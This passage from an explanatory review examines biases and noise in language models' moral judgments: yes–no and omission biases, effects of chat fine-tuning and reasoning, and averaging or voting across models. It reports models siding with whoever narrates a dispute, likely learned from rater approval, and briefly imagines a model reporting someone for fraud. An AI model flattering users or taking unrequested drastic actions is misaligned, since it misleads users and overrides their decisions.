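| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. All five shifted away from the statement they were judging. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option, such as "valid", in 86% of the neutral questions. Its answers implied the same judgment in only 67% of cases when it was asked whether it agreed, and in 41% when it was asked whether it disagreed. Some of this shift may come from the order of the options, because the neutral form always listed the same one first.

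Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar shift in judgments about values. Five models played survey respondents and judged 210 statements, such as that abortion should be legal. When they rated the statements from 0 to 10, 74.5% of their ratings counted as support. When they had to answer "yes" or "no", 60.7% of their answers did. Support was also lower than in the ratings when the models had to answer "1" or "0", whether "1" meant support (65.7%) or "0" did (58.7%), so the word "no" can't be the main cause. However, the comparison assumes that 5 marks the point of indifference on the rating scale. If the models give generous ratings to things they only half accept, the ratings could overstate their support.

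In a separate test with news headlines, the models did favour the word "no" or the negative answer. They judged 23.2% of headlines positive when asked whether the headline was positive, and 59.3% when asked whether it was negative. By Huang's formula, this is a bias of −0.36, towards "no". Lu and colleagues mention a household survey in Honduras in which people shifted the other way and were 13% more likely to say "yes" when they had only two options.

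Models can lean towards "no" on headlines, and some lean towards "yes" on contracts, so general moral caution is unlikely to fully explain their biases.

### Does fine-tuning cause the biases?

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the origin of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the raw or "pretrained" model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, the version fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the pretrained model and Centaur did not.

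Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, concluded that trying to make chatbots behave well had caused the biases. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. A rater who sees one reply at a time can't notice that the model would contradict itself if the question were asked the other way round. According to the paper, as quoted by 404 Media, the intuitions of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

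The comparison between the pretrained and chat versions is good evidence that something in Llama's chat training produced or strengthened the biases. Centaur's results show that further training does not always have this effect, and that the content of the training matters. We would expect these results if models pick up patterns in their training data, because Centaur learned from human choices and people in these studies showed no yes–no bias.

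The study does not identify which part of chat training is responsible. A company may train a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and please raters, and any of these could teach it to say "no" or to recommend doing nothing. Refusal training is an obvious candidate, but testing this would require versions of one model that differ only in their refusal training.

The pretrained model's apparent lack of bias is also hard to interpret. Such a model may not process the text as a question, and if its answers hardly depend on the dilemma, weak or erratic replies can hide a bias. Pretrained models are not free of bias in general either, since the Llama 2 ones that Tjuatja and colleagues tested probably overused the label "A". Fine-tuning may sometimes replace one bias with another.

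Another reason for caution is that companies fine-tune all their chat assistants, but the assistants do not share one bias. Huang estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased towards the word "no", while Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, was slightly biased towards "yes". "Fine-tuning" is therefore too broad an explanation. To test a narrower one, a researcher could fine-tune two different pretrained models on the same data, repeat this with another dataset, and see whether the bias depends on the data or the pretrained model.

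Chat training may also make models less like people in other ways. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that researchers recommend pretrained models, or models trained specifically on behaviour, for simulating people. In their research, Centaur matched people much better, even on tasks outside its training. This agrees with the fourth study, although Schröder and colleagues found that Centaur's judgments still differed from people's when small edits changed the meaning of a scenario.

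### Siding with the person who tells the story

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports another inconsistency, in which models side with whoever tells the story. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over an unpaid bill, and each describes the same events to the same model. If the model tells each that the other is to blame, at least one verdict must be wrong.

Whether this looks like bias or noise depends on how a researcher records the verdicts. They seem to switch back and forth with no common direction if the researcher records which flatmate the model blamed, but they all go the same way if the researcher records whether the model blamed the narrator. The inconsistency is therefore a bias, though a researcher could easily mistake it for arbitrary sensitivity to wording.

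The same tendency might help explain why van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models more often switched to blaming narrators when someone else told the story, though the new answer labels or chance could also explain this. Telling the story doesn't guarantee a favorable verdict, since claims of innocence made those models' judgments slightly harsher.

Models may learn to side with the person asking for advice because they are trained on ratings. People may give higher ratings to replies that support them, and the other party to the quarrel is not there to rate anything. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of a model. If it is right, the pretrained version should side with the asker less.

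A change of narrator can also change the evidence. Each flatmate may leave out facts that favour the other, so a model that takes each account as accurate could reasonably reach opposite verdicts. A fair test would keep the facts identical and change only who is speaking.

### Are these biases psychologically explicable?

Psychologists explain a human bias by describing how people understand a case and using that description to predict their judgments of new cases. For example, Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory of the trolley cases predicted that PosPush would not lower approval of Switch. A good explanation of a model's bias should also predict something beyond the answers that led to it.

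Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings of ten new dilemmas and a curve fitted to its earlier answers to predict its yes–no bias before looking at any of its yes–no answers to the new cases. For the word, the predicted average was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49. For position, they were −0.37 and −0.32. The averages were close, but predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, assuming the same average as before (−0.33) would have worked better.

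Haiku's bias is therefore regular enough to forecast on average. But the forecast takes the direction and strength of the bias from the model's past answers, and does not explain why the model prefers "no" or the last option.

Copying people does not explain the models' biases about answer formats. Survey respondents tend to agree and, in written surveys, to favour options near the top of the list. Sonnet 4.5 does the opposite on both counts. Luna's preference for affirmative answers looks more like human agreeableness, but it nearly vanished with the complementary pairs, whereas a person who agrees out of politeness should do so with most pairs of questions.

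Some human biases are also useful, which helps explain why people have them. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's mental shortcuts succeed in many circumstances, and suggests judging a model's biases by how well they work in practice. A preference for inaction might be acceptable by this standard, at least in an adviser, but it is hard to think of a circumstance in which a preference for the letter "B" would help someone reach a better moral judgment.

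Siding with the narrator is the bias most likely to have a psychological explanation, because it depends on the social situation and resembles flattery. But the explanation may lie mainly in the psychology of the people who rated the replies. They like support, so training on their ratings can make a model supportive even if it has no desire for approval.

The origin of omission bias is harder to explain. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed the bias, but the pretrained version did not, even though it had been trained on human writing. Human writing would be a likely source, because the bias depends on what happens in the story and people show it too. If the result holds for other models, the preference for inaction may have different origins in people and chat assistants.

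## Does longer reasoning reduce the inconsistency?

Many of a model's biases depend on the form of the question. A reasoning model can work out in its chain of thought that "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" concern the same choice, which could reduce these biases. Reflection does not always help people in this way, since wording swayed philosophers just as much when they had to stop and think. Reasoning could also add noise, since one different word early in the chain can lead to a different verdict.

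### The trolley cases in four wordings

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. o1-mini more often agreed to sacrifice one person to save several. Their prompt for Switch was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only "Yes or No" and give the number of deaths.

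Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with two ordinary models and two reasoning models, all from 2024 or early 2025. He then tried three other wordings, with 100 requests for each. One reversed the order to "No or Yes", one described the scenario instead of naming it, and one asked whether the action was "morally permissible". The table shows the percentage of "yes" replies to sacrificing one person.

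| Case and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Scenario described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Push, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Push, o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
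| Push, o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

On Switch, the reasoning models answered much the same way in all four wordings, while GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers ranged from 14% to almost 100%. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the models more robust on this case, not more utilitarian. GPT-4o took no side in most of its replies to the original prompt, refusing in 21% and giving no clear answer in 48%. He suspects that "Should I...?" sounds like a request for advice and triggers the model's safety training. That can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o said "yes" every time to the version that described the scenario, which changed only the opening sentence and kept the question.

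GPT-4o-mini was nearly as steady on Switch without any reasoning. But it kept saying "yes" even in a version that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its steadiness probably comes from a bias towards the word "yes".

On Push, GPT-4o never said "yes", whereas both reasoning models changed their answers considerably when the prompt described the scenario. Refusals explain only part of this change. o3-mini refused 86% of the original requests and none of those that described the scenario. Excluding refusals, its share of "yes" answers still rose from 14% (2 of 14 clear answers) to 71%.

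"Should" and "permissible" also differ in meaning. Anything a person should do is permissible, so a consistent judge could answer "yes" more often to the "permissible" question than to the "should" question, but not less often. Both reasoning models answered "yes" less often to "permissible" than to the "should" question that described the scenario. The "permissible" question only named the scenario, and the missing description may explain the difference.

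The models' consistent verdicts on Switch are only weak evidence that reasoning protects them from the effects of wording, because they were almost certain about that case and a bias could hardly show. Their verdicts on Push were closer to a tie in some wordings, and the wording had a large effect on them.

### The same prompt nine days later

On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original Switch prompt in 30% of 1,000 requests. On 14 March, Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same model version with the same settings and got "yes" in 14% of 100 requests. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine points between samples of these sizes. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier obtained a rate of 41.5% from the same version.

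OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, which run outside the model, though Himmelreich can't rule out other changes to its servers. Outright refusals rose from about 14% to 21%, which accounts for less than half of the lost "yes" answers. The rest became "no" or unclear replies. OpenAI labels each reply with a code for the server configuration that produced it. Himmelreich did not record these codes, which might have helped identify the cause.

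For someone who asks on both days, this is occasion noise. Resampling on a single day would not reveal it, because all the answers would share that day's shift. Himmelreich reports the fall only for GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether reasoning models are more stable over time.

### Which parts of the yes–no bias shrink?

Huang tested the same models with different amounts of reasoning, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. The table compares each model's answers without reasoning to its answers at the highest reasoning setting tested. Negative numbers mean a bias towards "no", the last option or the negative answer.

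| Model | Whole yes–no bias | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Pull of the affirmative answer, with letters as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.14 | +0.03 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.22 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
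| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 → −0.04 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.10 → +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | 0.00 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.07 | +0.42 → +0.22 |

Longer reasoning reduced the largest biases most. Sonnet 4.5 lost about three-quarters of its yes–no bias, and its preference for the letter "B" nearly disappeared. In Sonnet 4.6, reasoning removed most of the bias due to an answer's position but none of the bias due to the word itself. Luna's bias towards affirmative answers fell by almost half, but this improvement doesn't show in the ordinary yes–no scores, where its bias hardly changed.

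GPT-5.4-mini had almost no yes–no bias without reasoning. It leaned towards "yes" by 0.19 at the low reasoning setting and by 0.11 at the high setting. The margins of error are wide, but more reasoning does not always reduce bias.

Models do not always reason more when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99% of its replies, and Luna wrote none in 60%. Given a budget of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens. Comparisons between such settings are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

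Sonnet 4.6 also gave its answers at the maximum setting about two weeks after its other answers. A related measure of that model's preference for the first option drifted by 0.09 over seven weeks. Drift of the kind Himmelreich observed could therefore account for part of the apparent effect on position, a change of 0.11.

Reasoning also made the models' ratings more consistent across wordings. In all seven models, the scatter in each dilemma's ratings across Huang's 24 versions of the question was smaller at the highest reasoning setting. The reduction ranged from 12% in Opus 5 to 46% in Haiku 4.5. The effect of reasoning differed more between two open models that Huang tested separately. It cut the scatter from 0.40 to 0.18 in a Qwen model, but in Nemotron it left the scatter unchanged and increased the bias in yes-or-no answers.

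### Do models waver more when they re-check themselves?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 1,200 original and altered Reddit posts to four reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. When they changed how they asked for a verdict, 19.4% of the verdicts changed. In their earlier tests of ordinary models, about 23% of verdicts changed when they asked for the explanation first or moved the instructions to the system prompt.

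The small difference is hard to interpret. The figures for ordinary models come from 100 unaltered posts, and there is no self-disagreement rate for the reasoning models, so we can't tell how many of their flips were occasion noise. Claude with extended thinking changed 18.3% of its verdicts, more than the 11–13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it, but DeepSeek R1 changed 18.7%, less than the 19–27% for the ordinary DeepSeek V3.

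Three of the reasoning models expose their chains of thought. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used another model to find where these three re-checked themselves, for example by testing a conclusion against the facts or considering another interpretation. This happened in 45.8% of the chains. The models' verdicts agreed across the three ways of asking 37.9% of the time on posts where they re-checked themselves under all three, compared with 76.2% on posts where they never re-checked.

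A hard case can cause both re-checking and disagreement, so we can't infer that re-checking makes models inconsistent. When one model re-checked itself on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2% of the time, which suggests that something about the post prompted it. In the kidney study, people were also slower when they departed from their usual choice.

To learn whether re-checking helps or harms, a researcher would have to hold the case fixed, for example by comparing runs of the same model on the same post with and without re-checking.

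The direction of the flips may matter more than their number. In one set of 168 flips by reasoning models, 48 favoured the narrator and 38 went against the narrator. When the request changed, the ordinary models' flips favoured the narrator by 4.3 to 1. This could mean that reasoning removes a bias and leaves random noise. But the evidence is weak, because the paper doesn't explain how it got the 168 flips, and much of the ordinary models' lean towards the narrator came from the open format.

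### Longer reasoning and the share of variance

Hägele and colleagues did compare runs on the same question, though not on moral ones. They wanted to know how much of a model's error comes from variance between its own answers and how much from bias. Their measure is

variance share = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models each pass half of a set of programming tests, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One passes the same half every time, so its error is all bias and its variance share is 0%. The other passes each test in half of its runs. Its average score on every test is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.25. Its variance is also 0.25, so its variance share is 50%.

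The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software bugs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. In every model, the variance share was higher for questions that led to longer reasoning. But those questions were also harder, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one about re-checking.

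The researchers therefore split the answers to each science question at the median length of reasoning. The longer half had about the same accuracy but a much higher variance share, which suggests that the longer runs had more random scatter and less systematic bias. The pattern was similar on software tasks when they split runs by the number of actions the model took.

One possible reason is that small random differences build up along a chain of reasoning. If each step had a 2% chance of changing the direction of the reasoning, the chance of at least one change would be 18% over ten steps and 64% over fifty. However, a model may write more because its reasoning has already become confused, in which case the length would not be the cause of the inconsistency.

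Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of cause. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign that the answer is unstable, but asking for more reasoning doesn't seem to make answers noisier. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models go back and correct their mistakes, much as combining several answers reduces random error.

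In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower variance share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was unsteady. The variance share can rise even as a model becomes more consistent, if bias falls faster than variance. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the variance share doubles from 25% to 50%. On the hardest questions, bias did fall faster than variance as the models grew.

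These tasks have known answers, which Hägele and colleagues needed to measure bias, and none is a moral dilemma. Their closest test used open-ended questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For those questions, they measured only how much the replies varied, and the variation again rose with the length of reasoning.

They also warn that bias could dominate a model's errors when its training rewards something other than what its developers intended. This may well happen with moral advice, because raters can reward replies that side with them. More reasoning might then lead a model to the same wrong verdict more reliably.

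### When reasoning trades one error for the other

Removing a bias can expose noise that the bias had hidden. Suppose a model has no preference between two courses of action, but has a yes–no bias of −0.90. It answers "no" 95% of the time, both when asked whether it approves of a plan and when asked whether it opposes the plan. The two answers contradict each other about 90% of the time. Yet the model appears to have a settled view, because repeating either question gives a different answer only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95).

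If reasoning removes the bias but the model still has no preference, it will endorse the plan half of the time under both questions. Contradictions between the two questions then fall from 90% to 50%, but self-disagreement rises from 9.5% to 50%. If reasoning instead leads the model to endorse the plan 95% of the time under both questions, contradictions and self-disagreement will both be 9.5%. Reasoning therefore reduces both errors only if it leads the model to the same preference from run to run.

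Huang's results for Opus 5 look more like the second outcome. At maximum reasoning, the model went from almost always rejecting actions to almost always endorsing them over a narrow range of its acceptability ratings. Few dilemmas were close enough to a tie for the question's form to matter.

Reasoning also made Haiku 4.5 more decisive and reduced the number of dilemmas on which the bias could determine the verdict, but did not weaken the bias on those that remained. Reasoning cut the shift caused by the question's form by 59%, measured on the scale of the model's own ratings, but the range over which the model was undecided shrank by slightly more. By Huang's formula, the gap between the paired questions at an exact tie therefore rose from about 0.50 to 0.54.

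Reasoning can also change which action a model prefers. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards following a moral rule on two versions of a dilemma about medicine (−0.28 and −0.32). With reasoning set to high, it clearly favoured the greater good on both (+0.66 and +0.67). Two users who describe the same case in the same words could therefore get opposite advice if only one of them has reasoning switched on.

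## What does averaging correct?

A simpler remedy than longer reasoning is to collect several answers, from people or models, and combine them. Averaging ratings and taking a majority vote both reduce noise, but neither removes a bias that all the answers share, and a vote can make that bias worse.

### The error of an average

Suppose that n judges rate how wrong an act is and that a correct rating exists. Each rating is the sum of the correct rating, a bias that all the judges share, and a deviation with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The correlation between two judges' deviations, ρ, is 0 if the deviations are independent and 1 if they are always equal.

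The expected squared error of the average rating is bias² plus the variance of the average deviation. Squaring the sum of the n deviations produces n terms worth σ² on average, where a deviation multiplies itself, and n(n − 1) terms worth ρσ², where it multiplies another judge's. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average, and the result simplifies to

error of the average = bias² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

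The table shows this error for a bias of 0.2 and a σ of 0.4.

| Number of judges | Independent (ρ = 0) | Correlated (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Averaging more independent judges brings the error down towards 0.04, the squared bias. If the judges have a correlation of 0.5, the error can't fall below 0.12, and averaging four of them gives most of the possible reduction.

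In real moral cases the first term is unknown, but the second still shows how much averaging will reduce scatter.

The same error can be bias in one study and correlated noise in another. Suppose every judge misreads one story as a tale of revenge. In a study of that story alone, the misreading is a bias. In a study of a hundred stories, where shared misreadings make judges harsher on some and more lenient on others, it is noise that raises ρ, the correlation between judges' errors. Averaging over more judges doesn't remove it in either study.

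### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to votes on a question with a right answer. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows.

Averaging leaves a bias unchanged, but majority voting magnifies it. A judge who is right 60% of the time will cast 15 correct votes out of 25 on average. The majority is wrong only if chance reduces this to 12 or fewer, so it is right about 85% of the time. If the judge is instead wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 85% of the time.

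The theorem applies to each question separately. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half of the cases and 30% of the time on the other half, so the judge's accuracy also averages 60%. With 25 votes per case, the majority will almost always be right on the first half, but right only about 2% of the time on the second. Overall accuracy falls from 60% to 51%.

Voting can also increase moral inconsistency. A model might answer "no" 75% of the time both when asked whether it approves of a plan and when asked whether it opposes the plan. Single answers to the two questions would then contradict each other 63% of the time. If the model took a majority of 25 answers to each question, the two verdicts would contradict each other 99% of the time. Yet each verdict would look very stable, because repeating either vote would hardly ever change the result. Recording the percentages instead of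 the winners would expose the problem, since both questions would show about 75% "no".

### What each kind of average removes

The effect of an average depends on what varies between the answers.

| Answers combined | What averaging reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one wording, many times | Occasion noise | Everything else |
| One judge, many wordings | Case-specific wording effects and occasion noise | Biases common to all the wordings, and the judge's own severity |
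| Many people, one wording | Level, pattern and occasion noise | Biases that people share, such as the effect of the word "die" |
| Many models, one wording | Differences between models, and occasion noise | Biases that the models share, such as a lean towards inaction |

### Asking one person twice

In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether people could improve an estimate by averaging two of their own guesses. Participants answered eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess for each. Averaging the two guesses reduced the mean squared error from 555 for the first guess to 508. In a group who gave their second guesses three weeks later, averaging reduced the error from 542 to 447.

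Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 students in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). Averaging reduced the error again, from 589 to 541 without a delay and from 517 to 467 with one. The benefit of waiting was less clear, since averaging improved on the first guess by about the same amount in both groups.

These figures also suggest that averaging any number of similar guesses would remove at most about a fifth of the error. In the replication without a delay, the first and second guesses had an average error of 602, and averaging them reduced it by 61. Averaging two guesses halves the part of the error that differs from one guess to the next, so that part must be about 122, or a fifth of the total.

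A person might do better by approaching the question differently the second time. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Half the students just guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again on that basis. Averaging a student's two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in the first group and 4.1 points in the second. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's improved it by 7.1 points.

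Herzog and Hertwig explain the differences by how often two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If an event happened in 1750, guesses of 1720 and 1800 average 1760, which is closer than either. Guesses of 1700 and 1720 average 1710, which is no better than picking one at random. The guesses fell on opposite sides 8% of the time when students guessed again, 14% when they argued against themselves and 18% when the second guess came from someone else. Averaging can therefore reduce systematic errors too, if the judges err in different directions.

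*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of this experiment, argues that the special instructions are unnecessary. The difference between the two groups disappears under measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people repeat their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median improvement, which is zero for anyone who repeats more than half of their answers.

The advantage of asking someone else is better established. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that averaging many estimates from one person was hardly ever better than averaging two estimates from different people. Correlation between one person's errors can explain this. Averaging two people's answers halves the noise variance if their errors are independent. If one person's repeated errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging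 their answers can't reduce the variance by more than half, however many times they answer.

Averaging can be tested for accuracy on questions with known answers, but for moral judgments we can calculate only how much it improves consistency. In the retest study of sacrificial dilemmas, ratings given a week apart had a correlation of 0.66. If the changes were all noise, the average of two sessions would have a correlation of about 0.80 with the average of two more. But if someone had changed their mind, the average would mix their old and new views.

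### Asking one model many times

Averaging a model's repeated answers has the effect that the formula predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options across groups of up to 32 answers. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. Answers from fresh sessions deviate independently from the model's own average, so ρ is 0, but any mistake that the model makes every time counts as bias.

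Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging several attempts is impractical for a model that takes actions, because it usually can't undo the first one. A model can draft ten replies to a request for moral advice and combine them, but if it has already reported someone for fraud, nine more attempts won't undo the report.

Averaging may also have little noise to remove. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always repeated their verdicts on unaltered dilemmas. Averaging over repeats would therefore barely change those verdicts, even though surface edits to the dilemmas reversed about 7% of them.

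Averaging over wordings is more useful for such models. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that grade texts, and found that the most common verdict across several equivalent prompts agreed with people better than the verdict from a single prompt. A small program that predicted which verdicts were already stable reduced the number of requests per item from five to about two. The verdicts weren't moral judgments. If every wording asks "Do you approve?", taking the most common verdict won't remove a model's bias towards "no". Removing it requires asking the opposite question as well.

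### Panels of models

Combining different models should help if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models in one set, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

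Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing weak models on a panel with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

The cost of this correlation is easier to see as a number of "effective votes". A panel of n judges reduces noise as much as

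n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. With that correlation, no number of extra models could raise the figure above 2.6.

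The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation where the models erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

People did better by this measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three tests. But the comparison favours them, because the "correct" answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake shared by most people would have counted as correct.

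*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a test with independent answers. The majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote failed because the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

These comparisons with the best model are less relevant to moral questions, where no answer key identifies the best judge. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) instead compares the crowd's expected error with an individual's. Averaging ratings does not increase expected squared error by that standard, because the squared error of the average rating is never larger than the average squared error of the individual ratings. A majority vote, however, can have a larger expected error than an individual, as the example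 of the judge with 90% and 30% accuracy showed.

A mixed panel would reduce some moral biases more than others. One model's preference for "Case 1" can offset another's preference for "Case 2", but omission bias is harder to cancel. In the test that included the injured deer, the lean towards a double "no" still averaged about 24 percentage points across the eight models, even though Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way.

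### Judging alone before talking

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend precautions they call decision hygiene. They compare these precautions to handwashing, which prevents infections without revealing which ones. The central precaution is to collect judgments from several people before any of them knows what the others think.

A hospital committee choosing between two kidney patients could follow their advice in these steps:

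- Divide the decision into separate questions, such as urgency, expected benefit and time on the waiting list.
- Have each member rate the patients on one question at a time, alone and in writing, and put off any overall verdict.
- Show everyone the ratings and discuss the differences.
- Have each member give a final verdict privately, then combine the verdicts.

Separate questions keep a strong first impression from influencing the other answers. Private ratings keep ρ low because the first or most senior speaker can't sway the others. The book also recommends comparing cases instead of rating each on an absolute scale. This would help with punitive damages, where jurors agreed on how outrageous the conduct was but not on the dollar amount.

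Moral judgments seem vulnerable to this pull. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), participants judged everyday dilemmas and then learned how other people had judged the same dilemmas and how certain those people seemed. Disagreement weakened participants' judgments, especially when they were in the minority, even though they heard no new facts or arguments.

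Discussion can also introduce a bias that the individual judgments lacked. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated moral dilemmas alone and then discussed them in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After discussion, all six became more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Their ratings of dilemmas about indirect harm did not change significantly. Human groups shift in the same direction. *MAEBE* (2025) similarly found that the average of models' separate ratings poorly predicted their ratings in a group, which often moved towards the ends of the scale.

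Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, compared private votes with debate more directly. Five different models voted on 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, then debated until they agreed, for at most five rounds. Debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 36% to 95%, but it also widened the average gap from human preferences, from 0.209 for the pooled private votes to 0.315 for the final verdicts. One model, Qwen, had a gap of only 0.111 when it voted alone.

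Todorov and colleagues attribute the shift from moderate to extreme preferences to the debate, but taking a majority vote could produce the same shift without any debate. If five models each choose to spare the larger group 70% of the time, 70% of their pooled votes will be for sparing it, while a majority of the five will choose to spare it 84% of the time. The human benchmark consists of pooled votes, so private votes will tend to match it better than group verdicts do. To isolate the effect of debate, the researchers would have to compare the final verdicts with a simple majority of the private votes.

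Discussion can help when a question has an answer that people can reach by argument. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) divided a crowd into small groups that discussed factual questions separately, so a mistake in one group could not spread to the rest. Averaging the groups' conclusions was more accurate than averaging everyone's initial opinions. The committee procedure in *Noise* is a similar compromise between independence and discussion, since members record their own views before exchanging arguments.

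### A verdict that nobody holds

One objection to averaging moral views is that it can produce a verdict nobody holds. If half of a group thinks sacrificing one person to save five is plainly required, and the other half thinks it is plainly forbidden, their average rating is "neither", which everyone in the group rejects.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises a related objection to the authority of moral advice built from crowd judgments. A crowd can estimate the weight of an ox because there is a correct answer, but the average moral opinion often reflects the majority or the status quo, and may include the majority's prejudices. The paper calls a system built on such averages "populism without democracy", because the people whose judgments it uses can't debate or challenge the result.

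Neither objection applies when all the answers come from one judge and vary only by chance. The average is then an estimate of that judge's usual view. It may be mistaken, but it isn't a compromise between rival moralities.

When people really disagree, a defender of averaging can treat it as a fair way to decide rather than a way to discover the truth. Suppose one judge would sentence an offender to 6 years and another to 10. Neither would choose the average of 8, but without it the sentence depends on which judge is free that day. This defence works for quantities such as years or money, but not for the divided group, where "neither" settles nothing and reporting the split would be more honest.

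Voting on whole verdicts avoids the problem, because at least one person must support the winner, but voting on parts of a decision can bring it back. Suppose a school expels a pupil only if he cheated and knew he was breaking the rules.

| Committee member | Did he cheat? | Did he know the rules? | Expel him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
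| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

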